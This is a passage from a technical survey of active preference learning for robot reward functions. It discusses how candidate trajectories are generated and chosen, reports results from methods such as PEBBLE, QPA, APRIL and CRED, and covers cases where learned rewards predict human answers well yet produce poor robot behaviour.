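To compare the measures, the researchers drew 100 random weight vectors for each of three tasks and treated each vector as an estimate of every other. Over 1,000 combinations of user and problem per task, the correlation between alignment and the reward the robot would collect averaged 0.41 to 0.45, with individual values ranging from −0.39 to 0.96. The reward collected in one problem was also a weak predictor of the reward in another for the path-planning and driving tasks, with average correlations of 0.44 and 0.48, but a much better one for the drink-serving task, where the average was 0.80.

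These figures probably understate how useful alignment is. None of the weights were negative, so the estimates never pointed in opposite directions. This narrowed the range of alignment values, which tends to lower a correlation. The estimates were also random, whereas those from a learning program would cluster near the true weights. However, the researchers found cases in which an alignment of about 0.95 produced less than a quarter of the normalised reward.

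Alignment can also understate how well the learned weights work. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a 2021 study that used all three kinds of measure, points out that imperfect weights can still lead to the optimal trajectory. Evaluations in simulation should therefore report both alignment and regret, and measure regret on several problems not used for learning.

### Accurate predictions, bad behaviour

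Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, found the same gap between prediction and behaviour in simulated robots. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons per task, all answered according to a known reward, and then used reinforcement learning to optimise a robot's behaviour for each learned reward:

| Task | Correct predictions on test comparisons | Success rate with the learned reward | Success rate with the true reward |
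|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 97% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 98% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 93% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards were higher for the bad behaviour than for the good behaviour produced by training on the true reward. The bad behaviour therefore resulted from errors in the learned rewards, rather than from a failure of reinforcement learning to optimise them.

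The feeding task resembles the case of speed and clearance. Most training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. While the spoon is in front, its signed and absolute distances from the mouth are equal, so comparisons can't show which one matters. Once the spoon is behind the patient's head, the signed distance is negative and keeps falling as the spoon moves further away. The network had learned to minimise the signed distance, so the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even past it.

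In the reaching task, the training data contained a slight correlation between fast joint movement and high reward, and the optimised robot folded its arm and spun. Performance improved drastically when Tien and colleagues removed the features that didn't affect the true reward. This didn't help in the feeding task, because the true reward did depend on the misleading feature. In the scratching task, adding a feature that recorded whether the robot had scratched the itch made a difference, but more data and a larger network did not.

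The researchers used a fixed set of comparisons rather than choosing each question, and they suggest that active questioning may help. It can help only if the candidates include trajectories that break the correlation between features, such as one with the spoon behind the head. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, a 2024 paper on learning from fixed data, compares the problem to a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a trained agent can learn to run right rather than to reach the coin.

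Errors in the answers made the behaviour worse while test accuracy stayed high. Tien and colleagues examined this with EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. On the states in the training data, rewards learned from noisy answers were closer to the true reward than those learned from error-free answers, but they were further from it on the states that the optimised robots visited. The distance between two rewards therefore depends on which states the researcher uses to measure it.

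In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe et al. (2022) developed a related distance that uses only movements close to the training data. They report that it predicts the resulting policy's performance significantly better than earlier distances. But training had not covered the spinning arm or the spoon behind the head well, so a comparison confined to familiar movements could miss such failures. EPIC also needs the true reward, and *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) notes that this is missing in exactly the cases where reward learning is useful.

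### Asking about behaviour instead of weights

If behaviour is what counts, a program can use the agreement-based score of Ellis and colleagues instead of mutual information. Its formula is

score(Q) = Σ_q E[P(q | w) · P(q | w′) · f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | w)]

Here q ranges over the possible answers, w and w′ are independent draws from the current belief, and f measures how well two rewards agree on whatever the designer cares about. For each answer, the formula gives more influence to the weight vectors that make that answer likely. The program can therefore reuse the same posterior samples for every question instead of drawing new ones for each possible answer.

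Suppose the robot will only ever use trajectories on which speed and clearance rise together. The hurried and the cautious person agree about all of these, so the program has nothing left to learn that would matter. Then f is the same for every pair of draws, and every question gets the same score.

Ellis and colleagues tested the method on rewards learned in one setting and used in another. In a synthetic task, ten of the 15 features followed a different distribution in the new setting. In a feeding task, the questions showed one model of robot arm, and the reward had to work for a different one. In a language task, the questions compared comments from an online forum for veterinary advice, and the reward had to rank comments from a philosophy forum. The new scores beat mutual information in all three tasks.

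The answers came from simulated people, and the researchers judged the results by the kinds of agreement that their scores were designed to increase. They did not report the regret of a robot acting on the learned reward. Choosing f is also not straightforward, because in the language task the version that predicts answers did better than the version that compares rankings, even on the ranking measure. No choice of f can extend what the candidate set can reveal, since the answers still depend only on w·ψ.

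### When an unlearned direction does no harm

The robot doesn't need a direction it can't learn if the feature differences among all the trajectories it will later choose from also lie in S. The unlearned part w_⊥ then adds the same amount to the reward of every option and can't change which is best. The robot will therefore serve the hurried person and the cautious one equally well, even though no available trajectory distinguishes them.

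In language model training, for example, people compare two answers to the same prompt, so adding a bonus that depends only on the prompt changes none of their choices. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2023 paper on training language models from comparisons, proves that such a bonus doesn't change the optimal policy either, because the model also chooses only among answers to the same prompt. The equivalent for a car would be a feature fixed by the scenario, such as the number of other cars on the road.

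The argument weakens as the robot's range of tasks grows. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper on learning one person's reward across many tasks, shows that two reward functions lead to the same optimal behaviour in every possible task, where each task may add its own known reward, only if they differ by the same constant in every state. A direction that is harmless at one intersection may therefore matter at another.

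Between these extremes, the harm depends on how far the robot's options extend beyond S. Suppose that the program has learned w_S exactly and sets the rest of its estimate to zero. If the features of any two available trajectories differ by at most L_⊥ in the directions perpendicular to S, then

regret ≤ ‖w_⊥‖ · L_⊥

In the example with D and E, the true weights (0, 1) are the sum of w_S = (0.5, 0.5) and w_⊥ = (−0.5, 0.5). The largest perpendicular difference, L_⊥, is 7.8, between D and E, so the regret can be at most 5.5. The actual regret is 5. With only A, B and C, L_⊥ and the regret are both zero.

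A designer doesn't know w_⊥, but can calculate L_⊥ from the trajectories that the robot's planner proposes, without asking anyone a question. If L_⊥ is large, the designer can add trajectories or change the environment so that the features vary separately.

The robot can also act more cautiously. Wilde and Alonso-Mora propose adjusting the estimate so that the robot still does well in the problem it learned from and does as well as possible in the worst case elsewhere, but they do not test this. In the example, the answers are consistent with any weights between those of the hurried and the cautious person. To anyone with weights in that range, D is worth at least 0, C at least 3 and E at least 4. A robot that maximises this minimum picks E, which is also the cautious person's favourite.

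## Candidate sets built before learning starts

The trajectories in a candidate set have to differ in the features that matter, and those features have to vary independently enough for the learner to distinguish their effects from the answers. Whether they do depends largely on where the trajectories come from. A designer can feed random controls to a simulator, run a planner on sampled reward weights, or reuse recordings of a robot.

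| Source | What it covers | What it costs | Can people judge it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random controls | Mostly aimless behaviour, crowded into a small part of the feature space | One simulation per trajectory | Often there is little to choose between |
| Best trajectories for sampled weights | Behaviour that somebody might want, with few bad examples | One planning run per trajectory | Usually, because the behaviour has a purpose |
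| Recorded data | Whatever the robot did, including failures | Little, if the recordings exist | The motion is real, but a short clip may not show the outcome |

### Random controls

In their work on Gaussian processes, Bıyık and colleagues drew every action uniformly at random in simulations of driving, swimming and throwing. They found most of the resulting trajectories uninteresting. The car and the swimming robot moved slightly back and forth, and the throwing robot often failed to hit the object it was meant to throw.

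Random controls tend to cancel out when a new one is drawn at every step. If a car's acceleration takes a new random value between −1 and 1 at each step, its average over five steps is above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 5 per cent of the time. Over 50 steps, this happens in fewer than one in a billion trajectories. A designer can get more varied behaviour from the same simulator by drawing fewer values and holding each one for longer.

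A candidate set crowded with aimless trajectories harms random question selection more than active selection. If nine trajectories in ten are aimless, 81 per cent of random pairs compare two aimless trajectories, while a program that scores the pairs can skip them. Bıyık and colleagues compared the two approaches on the same sets, using simulated people, and learning was significantly faster with active selection in all three tasks.

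That result depends on how the researchers tested the learned rewards. The test trajectories also came from random controls, so most were aimless. The researchers therefore thinned the test set by Poisson disk sampling, which rejects any trajectory whose features are too close to those of one already kept. They warn that keeping too many test trajectories can make random questions look as good as active ones, or even better, because the program learns mostly about common behaviour from random questions. The thinned test is more relevant to a robot that will later plan purposeful behaviour, since such a robot will rarely have to choose between two aimless drives.

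### Trajectories that are best for someone

A designer can avoid aimless candidates by sampling reward weights and planning the best trajectory for each. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, built their sets this way because their acquisition function needs a best trajectory for every weight vector it considers. They measure regret as a ratio of costs, rather than as the difference in rewards used earlier to explain the method:

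regret of ξ_a under w_b = cost of ξ_a under w_b / cost of ξ_b under w_b

If a path has a cost of 12 for someone whose best path has a cost of 10, the ratio is 1.2. For driving, where the simulator uses rewards instead of costs, the researchers subtracted the ratio from 1.

They compared maximum regret with mutual information in three simulated tasks, with ten questions per run and 200 runs per task. In the third task, a mobile robot crosses a building in which a user has marked 18 areas as desirable or undesirable. The features are the length of the path in each area and the total travel time. The last column below gives the path error, the fraction by which the learned behaviour is worse than the user's optimum.

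| Task | Candidates for maximum regret | Candidates for mutual information | Path error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, 4 features | 200 best trajectories | 500,000 pairs of random trajectories | About equal overall |
| Driving, more features | 200 best trajectories | 500,000 pairs of random trajectories | Maximum regret: close to 0 after 8 questions. Mutual information: median about 0.05 after 10 |
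| Mobile robot, 19 features | 5 to 32 best paths | The same 5 to 32 paths | Maximum regret: 0 in nearly all runs after 5 questions. Mutual information: mean about 0.15 after 8 |

In the driving tasks, the two methods differed in both their scores and their candidates, so Wilde and colleagues also tried mutual information with the best trajectories. Its results did not change, which suggests that the advantage of maximum regret in the second task came from its score. For the mobile robot, however, mutual information did very poorly with random paths, so the researchers gave it the same paths as maximum regret. They don't explain why the source of the candidates mattered more here than in driving, but a random path through a building probably resembles few of the efficient routes the robot has to choose between.

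The small number of paths also limits what the program can learn about the weights. The feature differences among five paths span at most four dimensions, so comparing those paths cannot determine all 19 reward weights. Neither method estimated the weights well. Maximum regret still found good routes because many weight vectors share the same best path. But weights that produce a good route for one journey may not do so for another. When the researchers tested randomly generated weight estimates on several pairs of start and goal, the path error for one pair did not correlate with the error for another. In a driving task with four features, which describe the whole trip instead of particular places, the correlation between errors in different traffic situations was 0.92.

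Planning added further work, because the mobile robot needed a new set of paths for every start and goal. Its planner could always find the best path, but the optimiser used for driving sometimes returned poor trajectories. Wilde and colleagues therefore compared each result with trajectories they had sampled beforehand and used whichever was better.

They expected maximum regret to produce easy questions, because it looks for trajectories with very different costs. In the four-feature driving task, their simulated person had on average a 94 per cent chance of choosing the better option with maximum regret and an 84 per cent chance with mutual information. With more features, the figures were 96 and 92 per cent, and for the mobile robot both methods reached 99 per cent. As before, "easy" means easy according to the softmax model.

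*Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* tested optimised trajectories with 15 licensed drivers, who answered 100 questions each. The program computed these trajectories during the session. From the current belief, it picked the two weight vectors w_i and w_j that maximised

p(w_i) · p(w_j) + μ‖w_i − w_j‖

This is a version of the disagreement method described earlier, in which μ sets the balance between favouring probable weights and favouring weights that differ from each other. For each weight vector, the program ran its optimiser from ten random starting points and kept the best trajectory. Katz and colleagues then tested each person's learned reward on the same 75 pairs, which they had prepared by planning trajectories for random weights.

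Adding a feature learned by a neural network improved the predictions for 14 of the 15 people, by between 2 and 21 per cent. The study tested the learned feature and had no group that answered questions about random trajectories, so it doesn't show that people teach a robot better with optimised candidates. Optimisation also didn't exclude all strange behaviour. One participant often chose trajectories that went backwards, and the best trajectory under the reward learned from hand-written features began by backing up.

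A set of best trajectories can also leave out behaviour that the robot needs to learn to avoid. If no plausible user wants a collision, a good planner won't produce one, and the robot can't learn from any answer how much worse a collision is than a slow journey. It might then accept a collision to save time when it plans with the learned reward. Merker and colleagues raise a similar concern about safety filters. Running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe, but a filter would leave only acceptable behaviour, so they showed people simulated trajectories instead. They cite work arguing that reward models calibrated on such filtered data give too much reward to behaviour people reject.

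A designer can restore some bad examples by also planning trajectories for weights that few people would have, such as a negative weight on following the road. The designer can also mix in random trajectories.

### Recorded robot data

Recordings need no planner and often contain both successes and failures. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tested active and random selection on 12 datasets from D4RL, a public collection used to train simulated robots from fixed data. The datasets include recordings of running robots of varying skill, a robot hand twirling a pen, and movement through mazes. A human operator controlled the hand in some pen recordings, and a trained program controlled it in others.

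For each dataset, the researchers drew 150,000 pairs of 50-step segments. After eight initial answers, each program asked 60 questions, chosen either at random or by mutual information. Simulated people gave the wrong answer about 5 to 15 per cent of the time. The reward was a neural network, and the researchers compared five ways of representing the belief about it. They measured how well each program predicted answers to 3,000 test questions over the whole session, and averaged the results over tasks and 12 repetitions:

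| How the program represents its belief | Gain from active selection | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained networks | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| A Gaussian approximation around one trained network | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Samples of the network's last layer | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| A Kalman filter over a few combinations of the network's parameters | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| One network with random parts switched off | −0.02 | 0.825 |

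Every row used the same candidate pool, so the benefit of active selection also depended on how the program represented its uncertainty. The Kalman filter, the researchers' own method, was one of the two best overall. It already learned well from random questions, which may have left less room for active selection to improve it.

The acquisition function mattered too. The two best methods did no better overall when they chose the questions on which the sampled rewards disagreed most, or those with the least predictable answers, than when they chose questions at random. In two tasks, one of which used the human-operated pen recordings, the Kalman filter did much worse with the disagreement score than with random questions.

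The researchers also repeated the experiment with answers that other researchers had collected from crowd workers. Active selection didn't beat random selection with any of the five methods, and none of them predicted the answers well. The researchers suspect that the workers wanted different things, while each program was designed to learn a single reward. The workers' mistakes may also have differed from those of the simulated people. The experiment shows that an advantage in simulation can disappear with human answers, though it doesn't show that active questions fail with a single real person.

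Differences in prediction also largely disappeared when the researchers trained robots with the learned rewards. All five methods led to similar performance, equal to or slightly below that of training with the true reward. Errors in a learned reward can go unnoticed in this test, because a program trained only on expert recordings can learn to copy the expert largely regardless of the reward. The researchers therefore also trained robots with the reward set to zero, to check whether the reward mattered on each dataset.

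Finally, the researchers tried recordings of real robots from SOAR, a dataset collected by five robot arms doing tasks such as putting a block in a bowl. Each attempt is labeled only as a success or a failure, so they paired successes with failures and treated the success as the preferred trajectory. Many of the task datasets contained too few attempts or far too many failures, and only three tasks were usable.

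Such an imbalance reduces the number and variety of pairs. Fifty successes and 50 failures form 2,500 pairs, while five successes and 95 failures form only 475, each of which includes one of the same five successes. Even a balanced set of such pairs doesn't show which of two successes is better, so it can't directly teach a robot to put the block down gently. The Kalman filter and the last-layer method learned best on the three tasks, but the researchers tested the difference between active and random selection for statistical significance only on the D4RL datasets.

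### Scaling, near-duplicates and demonstrations

After generating the trajectories, the designer has to put their features on a common scale. If w has length at most 1, the choice of units changes the program's predictions before the first question. Suppose one trajectory has 0.3 metres more clearance than another, and a person has a weight of 1 on clearance and 0 on every other feature. The softmax model gives that person a 57 per cent chance of choosing the trajectory with more clearance. If the designer records clearance in centimetres and keeps the same prior, the difference becomes 30 and the predicted chance rises to almost 100 per cent. A difference in speed of 3 metres per second would then hardly affect the predicted answers, except for people with almost no weight on clearance.

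Katz and colleagues scaled their hand-written features to a magnitude of at most 1. If the designer instead standardises the features, as in the Mountain Car example, the result depends on the trajectories used to calculate the mean and standard deviation. For example, if the average speeds of aimless drives have a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second, a purposeful drive that is 2 metres per second faster than average gets a scaled speed of 20. A designer can avoid such large values by estimating the scale from behaviour that the robot might use. The robot must then plan with the same scale, because the reward weights were learned for features on that scale.

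A search by mutual information avoids pairing near-duplicates with each other, so they mainly waste computing time. Random selection may pair them. Bıyık and colleagues applied Poisson disk sampling only to their test set, but a designer could thin the candidates in the same way. Cutting 1,000 trajectories to 200 leaves 19,900 pairs, about 4 per cent of the original number.

Thinning leaves every rejected trajectory within the chosen distance r of one that remains, so by the earlier argument about coverage, the best remaining pair is at most 1.3r bits worse than the best original pair. But thinning by features can remove trajectories that look different to a person in ways the features don't capture.

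If demonstrations are available, the program can form its initial belief from them. The APReL library does this with Bayes' rule, which it also uses to update the belief from answers. Its developers cite a proof that it is best to use demonstrations before asking questions.

A designer can also add a demonstration to the candidate set, but it adds little on its own because it may be the only good trajectory among hundreds of aimless ones. If every plausible user prefers the demonstration to a random trajectory by at least 5 units of reward, the program can predict the answer with at least 99.3 per cent confidence, so asking provides at most 0.06 bits of information. Adding slightly altered versions of the demonstration would allow more useful comparisons, because people could reasonably disagree about which version is best.

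### Focusing the questions on particular features

To learn about one feature, a designer could build a set of trajectories that differ mainly in that feature. Merker and colleagues instead used one broad set and changed the program's belief. They drew 5,000 random pairs of start and goal positions for a simulated robot arm and connected each pair by a straight line in the space of joint angles. They then applied ten random smooth deformations to each path, producing 50,000 trajectories. They used 60 per cent of these for both the simulated demonstrations and the questions, and the rest for validation and testing.

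After the demonstrations, the program sorts the features into three groups. It keeps what it has learned about well-taught features, discards what it has learned about poorly taught ones, and treats the weights of irrelevant features as near zero.

Suppose the program has a confident estimate of how far to stay from a laptop but has no information about how far to stay from a person. A pair of trajectories that differs only in distance from the laptop then scores close to zero, while a pair that differs in distance from the person can score highly. Choosing pairs by mutual information therefore selects those that differ in the feature the program has learned little about, although nobody built the candidate set around that feature.

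In two simulated tasks, the corrected belief gave an average reward 13.0 per cent higher than the standard method after five questions and 11.3 per cent higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8 per cent, after four questions in one configuration. Removing the misleading evidence from the belief also worked better than keeping the original belief and scoring questions only by their information about the poorly taught features.

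The corrected belief also significantly improved the learned reward in the 12-person study described earlier. However, that study used the correct grouping of the features. In simulation, the program sometimes treated a well-taught feature as poorly taught, discarded useful evidence and started with a worse reward.

The composition of the set still mattered when the researchers planned paths for a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The program had to learn to keep the knife away from a cat and a stove and to avoid pointing it at the cat. In the candidate paths, the knife pointed in many directions, largely independently of its distance from the cat or the stove. When the demonstrations had been given without regard for the knife's direction, random questions led to much the same behaviour as actively chosen ones after ten answers, because any method could easily find a useful comparison.

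Trajectories that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove were rarer. When one of those distances had been neglected in the demonstrations, random questions led to paths that passed closer to the neglected object than paths from the corrected belief did. Choosing questions should help most in such cases, because if one pair in 50 is useful, ten random questions have an 82 per cent chance of including none.

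But the standard active method also passed too close in those cases, even though it used mutual information to search the same set. It started from the uncorrected demonstrations, which probably made it too confident about the neglected distance and led it to score useful questions low.

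## Candidate sets renewed during learning

A designer who prepares all the trajectories before the first question has to guess which behaviour will matter later. The program can instead renew the candidate set as it learns. It generates new trajectories from its current belief about w, or from the policy it is training (the rule by which the robot picks its actions), and searches them for a good question as before. It therefore has to generate trajectories and compute their features repeatedly instead of once.

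The main argument for renewal is that a fixed set can't contain behaviour that the robot discovers later. None of the ten random drives in the Mountain Car example reached the flag, so no question could cover what the car should do there. In the simulated feeding example, the error in the learned reward became visible only when the robot optimised that reward and moved its spoon past the patient's mouth. If the program had kept renewing the set, clips of the spoon going too far could have entered it, and a person could have rejected them.

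However, planning or training has to run during the session, which restores some of the waiting time that a finite set avoids. An early mistake can also narrow the range of trajectories the program shows. Suppose the cautious person wrongly picks the faster trajectory, so the belief in the hurried person rises to 0.95. The program can score a fixed set with 1,000 posterior samples, but it may only have time to plan for ten. As in the earlier sampling example, all ten will probably represent the hurried person, and the new set would contain ten copies of the same fast trajectory. No question from that set can correct the mistake, whereas a fixed set would still contain trajectories that trade speed for clearance.

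### Challenging the best behaviour so far

*APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), an early method that renews its candidates during learning, was intended for swarms of robots. It assumes that an expert can't write down a reward for each robot or demonstrate what it should do, but can tell which of two attempts went better. In each round, the program runs a new policy and asks the expert whether the resulting trajectory is better than the best one so far. The preferred trajectory is then used for comparison in the next round.

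To choose the new policy, the program estimates how good the better of the two trajectories will be:

score(ξ) = average over w of max(w·Φ(ξ), w·Φ(ξ_best))

Suppose the best trajectory so far has features (2, 2), and the hurried and the cautious person are equally likely. A new trajectory at (3, 3) scores 3, because both people would prefer it. One at (3, 0) scores 2.5, because the hurried person would switch to it for a reward of 3 and the cautious person would keep the old one for a reward of 2. The program therefore shows (3, 3), although the answer provides no information about w. If it maximized mutual information instead, it would show (3, 0), and the answer would provide 0.30 bits.

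The features also change as the robot learns. The program groups similar sensor and motor readings into clusters and describes a trajectory by the share of time it spends in each. When a policy takes the robot somewhere unfamiliar, the program adds a cluster and gives all earlier trajectories a share of zero in it. A single best-fitting w would give the new cluster no weight, so the robot would have no reason to explore it. Averaging over every w that fits the answers avoids this, but takes too long when w has many dimensions. APRIL therefore uses just two weight vectors, one fitted as if the new trajectory had won its comparison and one as if it had lost, and weights each vector by a rough estimate of its probability.

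Generating the candidates also takes work. A small change to a neural-network policy can change the robot's behaviour completely, so the program can't easily work backwards from desired features to a policy that would produce them. In a test with random disturbances, it averaged each policy's score over 11 runs.

Akrour and colleagues tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment, in which the policy sets the drug dose. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward from a demonstration. Averaged over 101 runs, APRIL matched inverse reinforcement learning after 15 rounds in both tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning took only seven rounds in Mountain Car and two in the treatment task, but it started with an expert's trajectory.

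The simulated experts followed a fixed rule and never made a mistake. With a real person, one wrong answer could make a worse trajectory the standard for later comparisons. Akrour and colleagues leave robustness to such mistakes for future work.

### Questions from the agent's own experience

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, so it produces new behaviour whether or not anyone asks questions about it. Many programs store this behaviour in a replay buffer and reuse it for training. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) also draws its questions from the buffer. A person compares two short clips, called segments, and the program uses the answers to train a neural network that predicts reward. The agent then practises with the new reward and adds new behaviour to the buffer for later questions.

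The program recalculates the rewards of all stored experience whenever the learned reward changes, because the old values would mislead the agent. Before the first question, it lets the agent explore with a bonus for reaching states far from those already stored. Without this stage, the first clips would show random movements that people would find hard to judge.

To choose a question, the program draws a large batch of pairs from the buffer and ranks them. It can pick the pairs for which the predicted answer varies most across three reward networks that start from different random values. By default, PEBBLE instead picks the pairs with the least predictable answers. Like volume removal, this can favour two clips that are nearly equally good.

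Lee and colleagues found that both rankings beat random choice for a simulated four-legged robot. In the simpler Walker and Cheetah tasks, the rankings did no better than random choice. The researchers also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip by answering 50 questions themselves. A fixed set generated with random controls would be unlikely to contain a backflip.

### Clips of behaviour the agent has abandoned

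A replay buffer also keeps behaviour that the agent no longer shows. Suppose it contains 100 trajectories, and only the last ten resemble what the agent does now. If the program picks clips at random, about one pair in 100 will consist of two recent clips.

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that asking about old clips can waste answers. An answer may improve the learned reward overall but do little for the current policy if the agent no longer visits the states in the clip. In their example, an agent has to cross a square to reach a goal, and the program can ask only eight questions. Clips chosen at random or by disagreement often came from places the agent no longer went. The agent learned faster when the program asked only about recent clips.

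Their remedy is to draw questions only from the most recent trajectories, usually the last ten, and to pick the pairs at random. PEBBLE kept 100 trajectories for this purpose. The full method, QPA, also takes half of the agent's training experience from the recent trajectories and cuts each answered pair into 20 shorter pairs. The table compares it with PEBBLE, using disagreement to choose questions, and with SURF, which adds the program's own guesses for pairs that nobody has judged. The figures are average scores, except for the last row, which gives success rates:

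| Task | Answers | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | Training with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 47% | 65% | 92% |

These averages come from five training runs per method. In the drawer task, the standard deviation was more than 40 percentage points for each of the three methods, so that row is weak evidence.

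The table also doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of questions, because QPA changes the training as well. Hu and colleagues therefore added only the recent-clip rule to PEBBLE in three walking and running tasks. The current policy was then much more likely to produce the behaviour shown in the questions, and performance improved considerably. In these tasks, random questions about recent behaviour were more useful than ranked questions about a larger, older set.

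Performance fell when the program took 20 or 50 per cent of its questions from the whole buffer, including older clips. These tests don't show whether older clips would help to correct a mistaken answer, because the simulated person never gave one. If the buffer is very small, its clips may be too similar to produce useful answers. Hu and colleagues tried buffers of 5, 10 and 50 trajectories and generally favour 10.

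They also tried the method on the running task with 100 answers from two people, and it again learned more efficiently than PEBBLE. The human answers corrected a flaw in the hand-written reward, which measured only forward speed and so gave a higher score to a robot lying down and sliding forward than to one standing still.

A simple bound explains why the recent states matter. If the learned reward is wrong by an average of ε on the states that the current policy visits, its estimated value is wrong by at most

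ε/(1 − γ) + α

Here γ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards, and α is the error in estimating the policy's value from the learned reward. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 adds at most 1 to the error in value. Reward errors elsewhere don't affect this bound, but they can still mislead the agent when it considers a different policy. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the learned reward may differ from the true one even when it guides the current policy well. Such a reward may be unsuitable for a robot that must plan in new places.

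### Planning for several possible people

The CRED method aims to learn a reward that also works in other environments. It plans a trajectory for each of several varied weight vectors, which it selects from a larger sample drawn from the belief. The larger sample is practical because drawing a weight vector takes far less computation than planning a trajectory, and it reduces the risk from an early mistake. In the example with the cautious person, drawing 100 vectors instead of ten raises the chance of including at least one cautious vector from 38 to 99 per cent. The program would keep that vector because it points in a different direction from the others.

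Planning for people with different preferences helps only if their routes differ. Suppose a delivery robot can take a 100-metre shortcut or a 150-metre detour, both paved. Someone who wants the shortest route and someone who dislikes grass would both choose the shortcut, so comparing their plans would provide no information. If the program puts grass on the shortcut, the second person may prefer the detour, which would give two different plans to compare.

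The amount of grass also determines which trade-off the person is asked about. With 10 metres of grass, the person has to decide whether avoiding one metre of grass is worth walking five extra metres of pavement. With 25 metres of grass, they have to decide whether it is worth walking two. Changing the map can therefore produce several different questions from the same two routes instead of only one.

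CRED searches for a useful environment as follows:

1. Choose the settings of an environment, such as the surface of each street.
2. Plan a trajectory in it for each selected weight vector, and find the pair with the highest mutual information.
3. Use that score to update a Gaussian process, which predicts the scores of environments the program hasn't tried.
4. Try the environment with the highest sum of predicted score and a bonus for uncertainty.
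5. After a set number of attempts, ask about the best pair found.

If the program tries 20 environments and plans for ten weight vectors in each, it needs 200 plans for one question. This can take a long time if planning means training a policy. The method also assumes that the person's preferences stay the same when the environment changes.

### What changing the environment adds

In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) tested an early version with ten simulated people. In a grid world of 15 by 15 squares, the robot had to cross brick, gravel, sand or grass. The researchers used one map for learning and three others for testing. In the street-map task, the robot learned on a small artificial network of nine junctions, then had to plan routes on real streets. The features in this task were distance, travel time and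 changes in elevation.

The comparison included a search of random trajectories by mutual information and a policy trained for the average of the current belief, which took a random action 25 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested the two parts of CRED separately. The table shows how much reward the robot lost on the test maps, as a percentage of what it would have earned by planning with the true reward:

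| Source of the questions | Grid world | Street maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random trajectories | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the average belief | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| Policy for the average belief, environment altered | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Plans for sampled weights, environment unchanged | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED: plans for sampled weights, environment altered | 0.70% | 0.01% |

Neither part alone did better than random trajectories. Altering the environment even made the average-belief policy much worse on street maps. The two parts seem to depend on each other, since a new environment is useful only if the program also plans trajectories that reveal the environment's trade-offs.

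CRED reduced the loss by 84 per cent in the grid world and 97 per cent on street maps, compared with random trajectories. But the street-map reduction amounts to only about a third of a percentage point, and Tung and colleagues report statistical significance only for the grid world. They attribute the strong performance of random trajectories to their variety, since those trajectories didn't have to reach the goal.

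The 2026 version of *CRED* covers a modified Lunar Lander, a robot arm carrying coffee over a cluttered table, and a delivery robot. The program could change the wind, the positions of objects or the surfaces of streets. The correlation between true and learned rewards, measured over a grid of feature values, reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the arm and 0.906 for the delivery robot.

The policy for the average belief levelled off at about 0.6. The researchers based this method on the deep reinforcement learning approach that PEBBLE extends, but replaced its neural-network reward with a linear one. Hu and colleagues measured how well an agent performed its task, so this method's poor result doesn't contradict theirs. A program can learn enough to improve one policy without learning how the person would judge every combination of features.

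The 2026 tests also separate the benefit of choosing environments from that of having more of them. The researchers compared CRED with a version that planned for sampled weights in the same number of randomly chosen environments. CRED did better in all three tasks. However, it didn't outperform random trajectories in random environments for the delivery robot, so the extra planning was not always necessary for an accurate reward.

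Twenty-five people then tried three methods, answering six questions per task with each. The researchers told them to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, so that there was a true reward to compare with. The table gives the medians:

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories and environments | Policy for the average belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward correlation, robot arm | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
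| Reward correlation, delivery robot | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Mental workload (lower is better) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

CRED's advantages were statistically significant, except for its advantage over random trajectories in the robot-arm correlation. The participants' ratings suggest that planned behaviour is easier to judge than random behaviour, although random behaviour can be as informative in simulation.

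The correlations are harder to interpret because the researchers chose an exact set of true weights but gave participants only general instructions. A participant could follow those instructions and still weigh distance against terrain differently from the researchers. The study also had no group that saw planned trajectories in an unchanged environment, so it doesn't show how much people benefited from the altered environments alone.

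### Showing people better trajectories

A program can learn efficiently and still seem to the person to be making no progress. Dennler, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving through Interaction*, trace this problem to mutual information. Once the program has a good estimate of w, it looks for trajectories that are almost equally good under that estimate but very different from each other, and these may all be mediocre.

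For example, suppose the robot can produce any features within a circle of radius 1, and the estimated reward weights are (1, 0). The most different pair with equal rewards is (0, 1) and (0, −1), and both trajectories have a reward of 0. The person sees much better behaviour in the pair (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), where both trajectories have a reward of 0.8. But these trajectories are 1.2 apart instead of 2, so the person's answer provides roughly a third as much information about the second weight.

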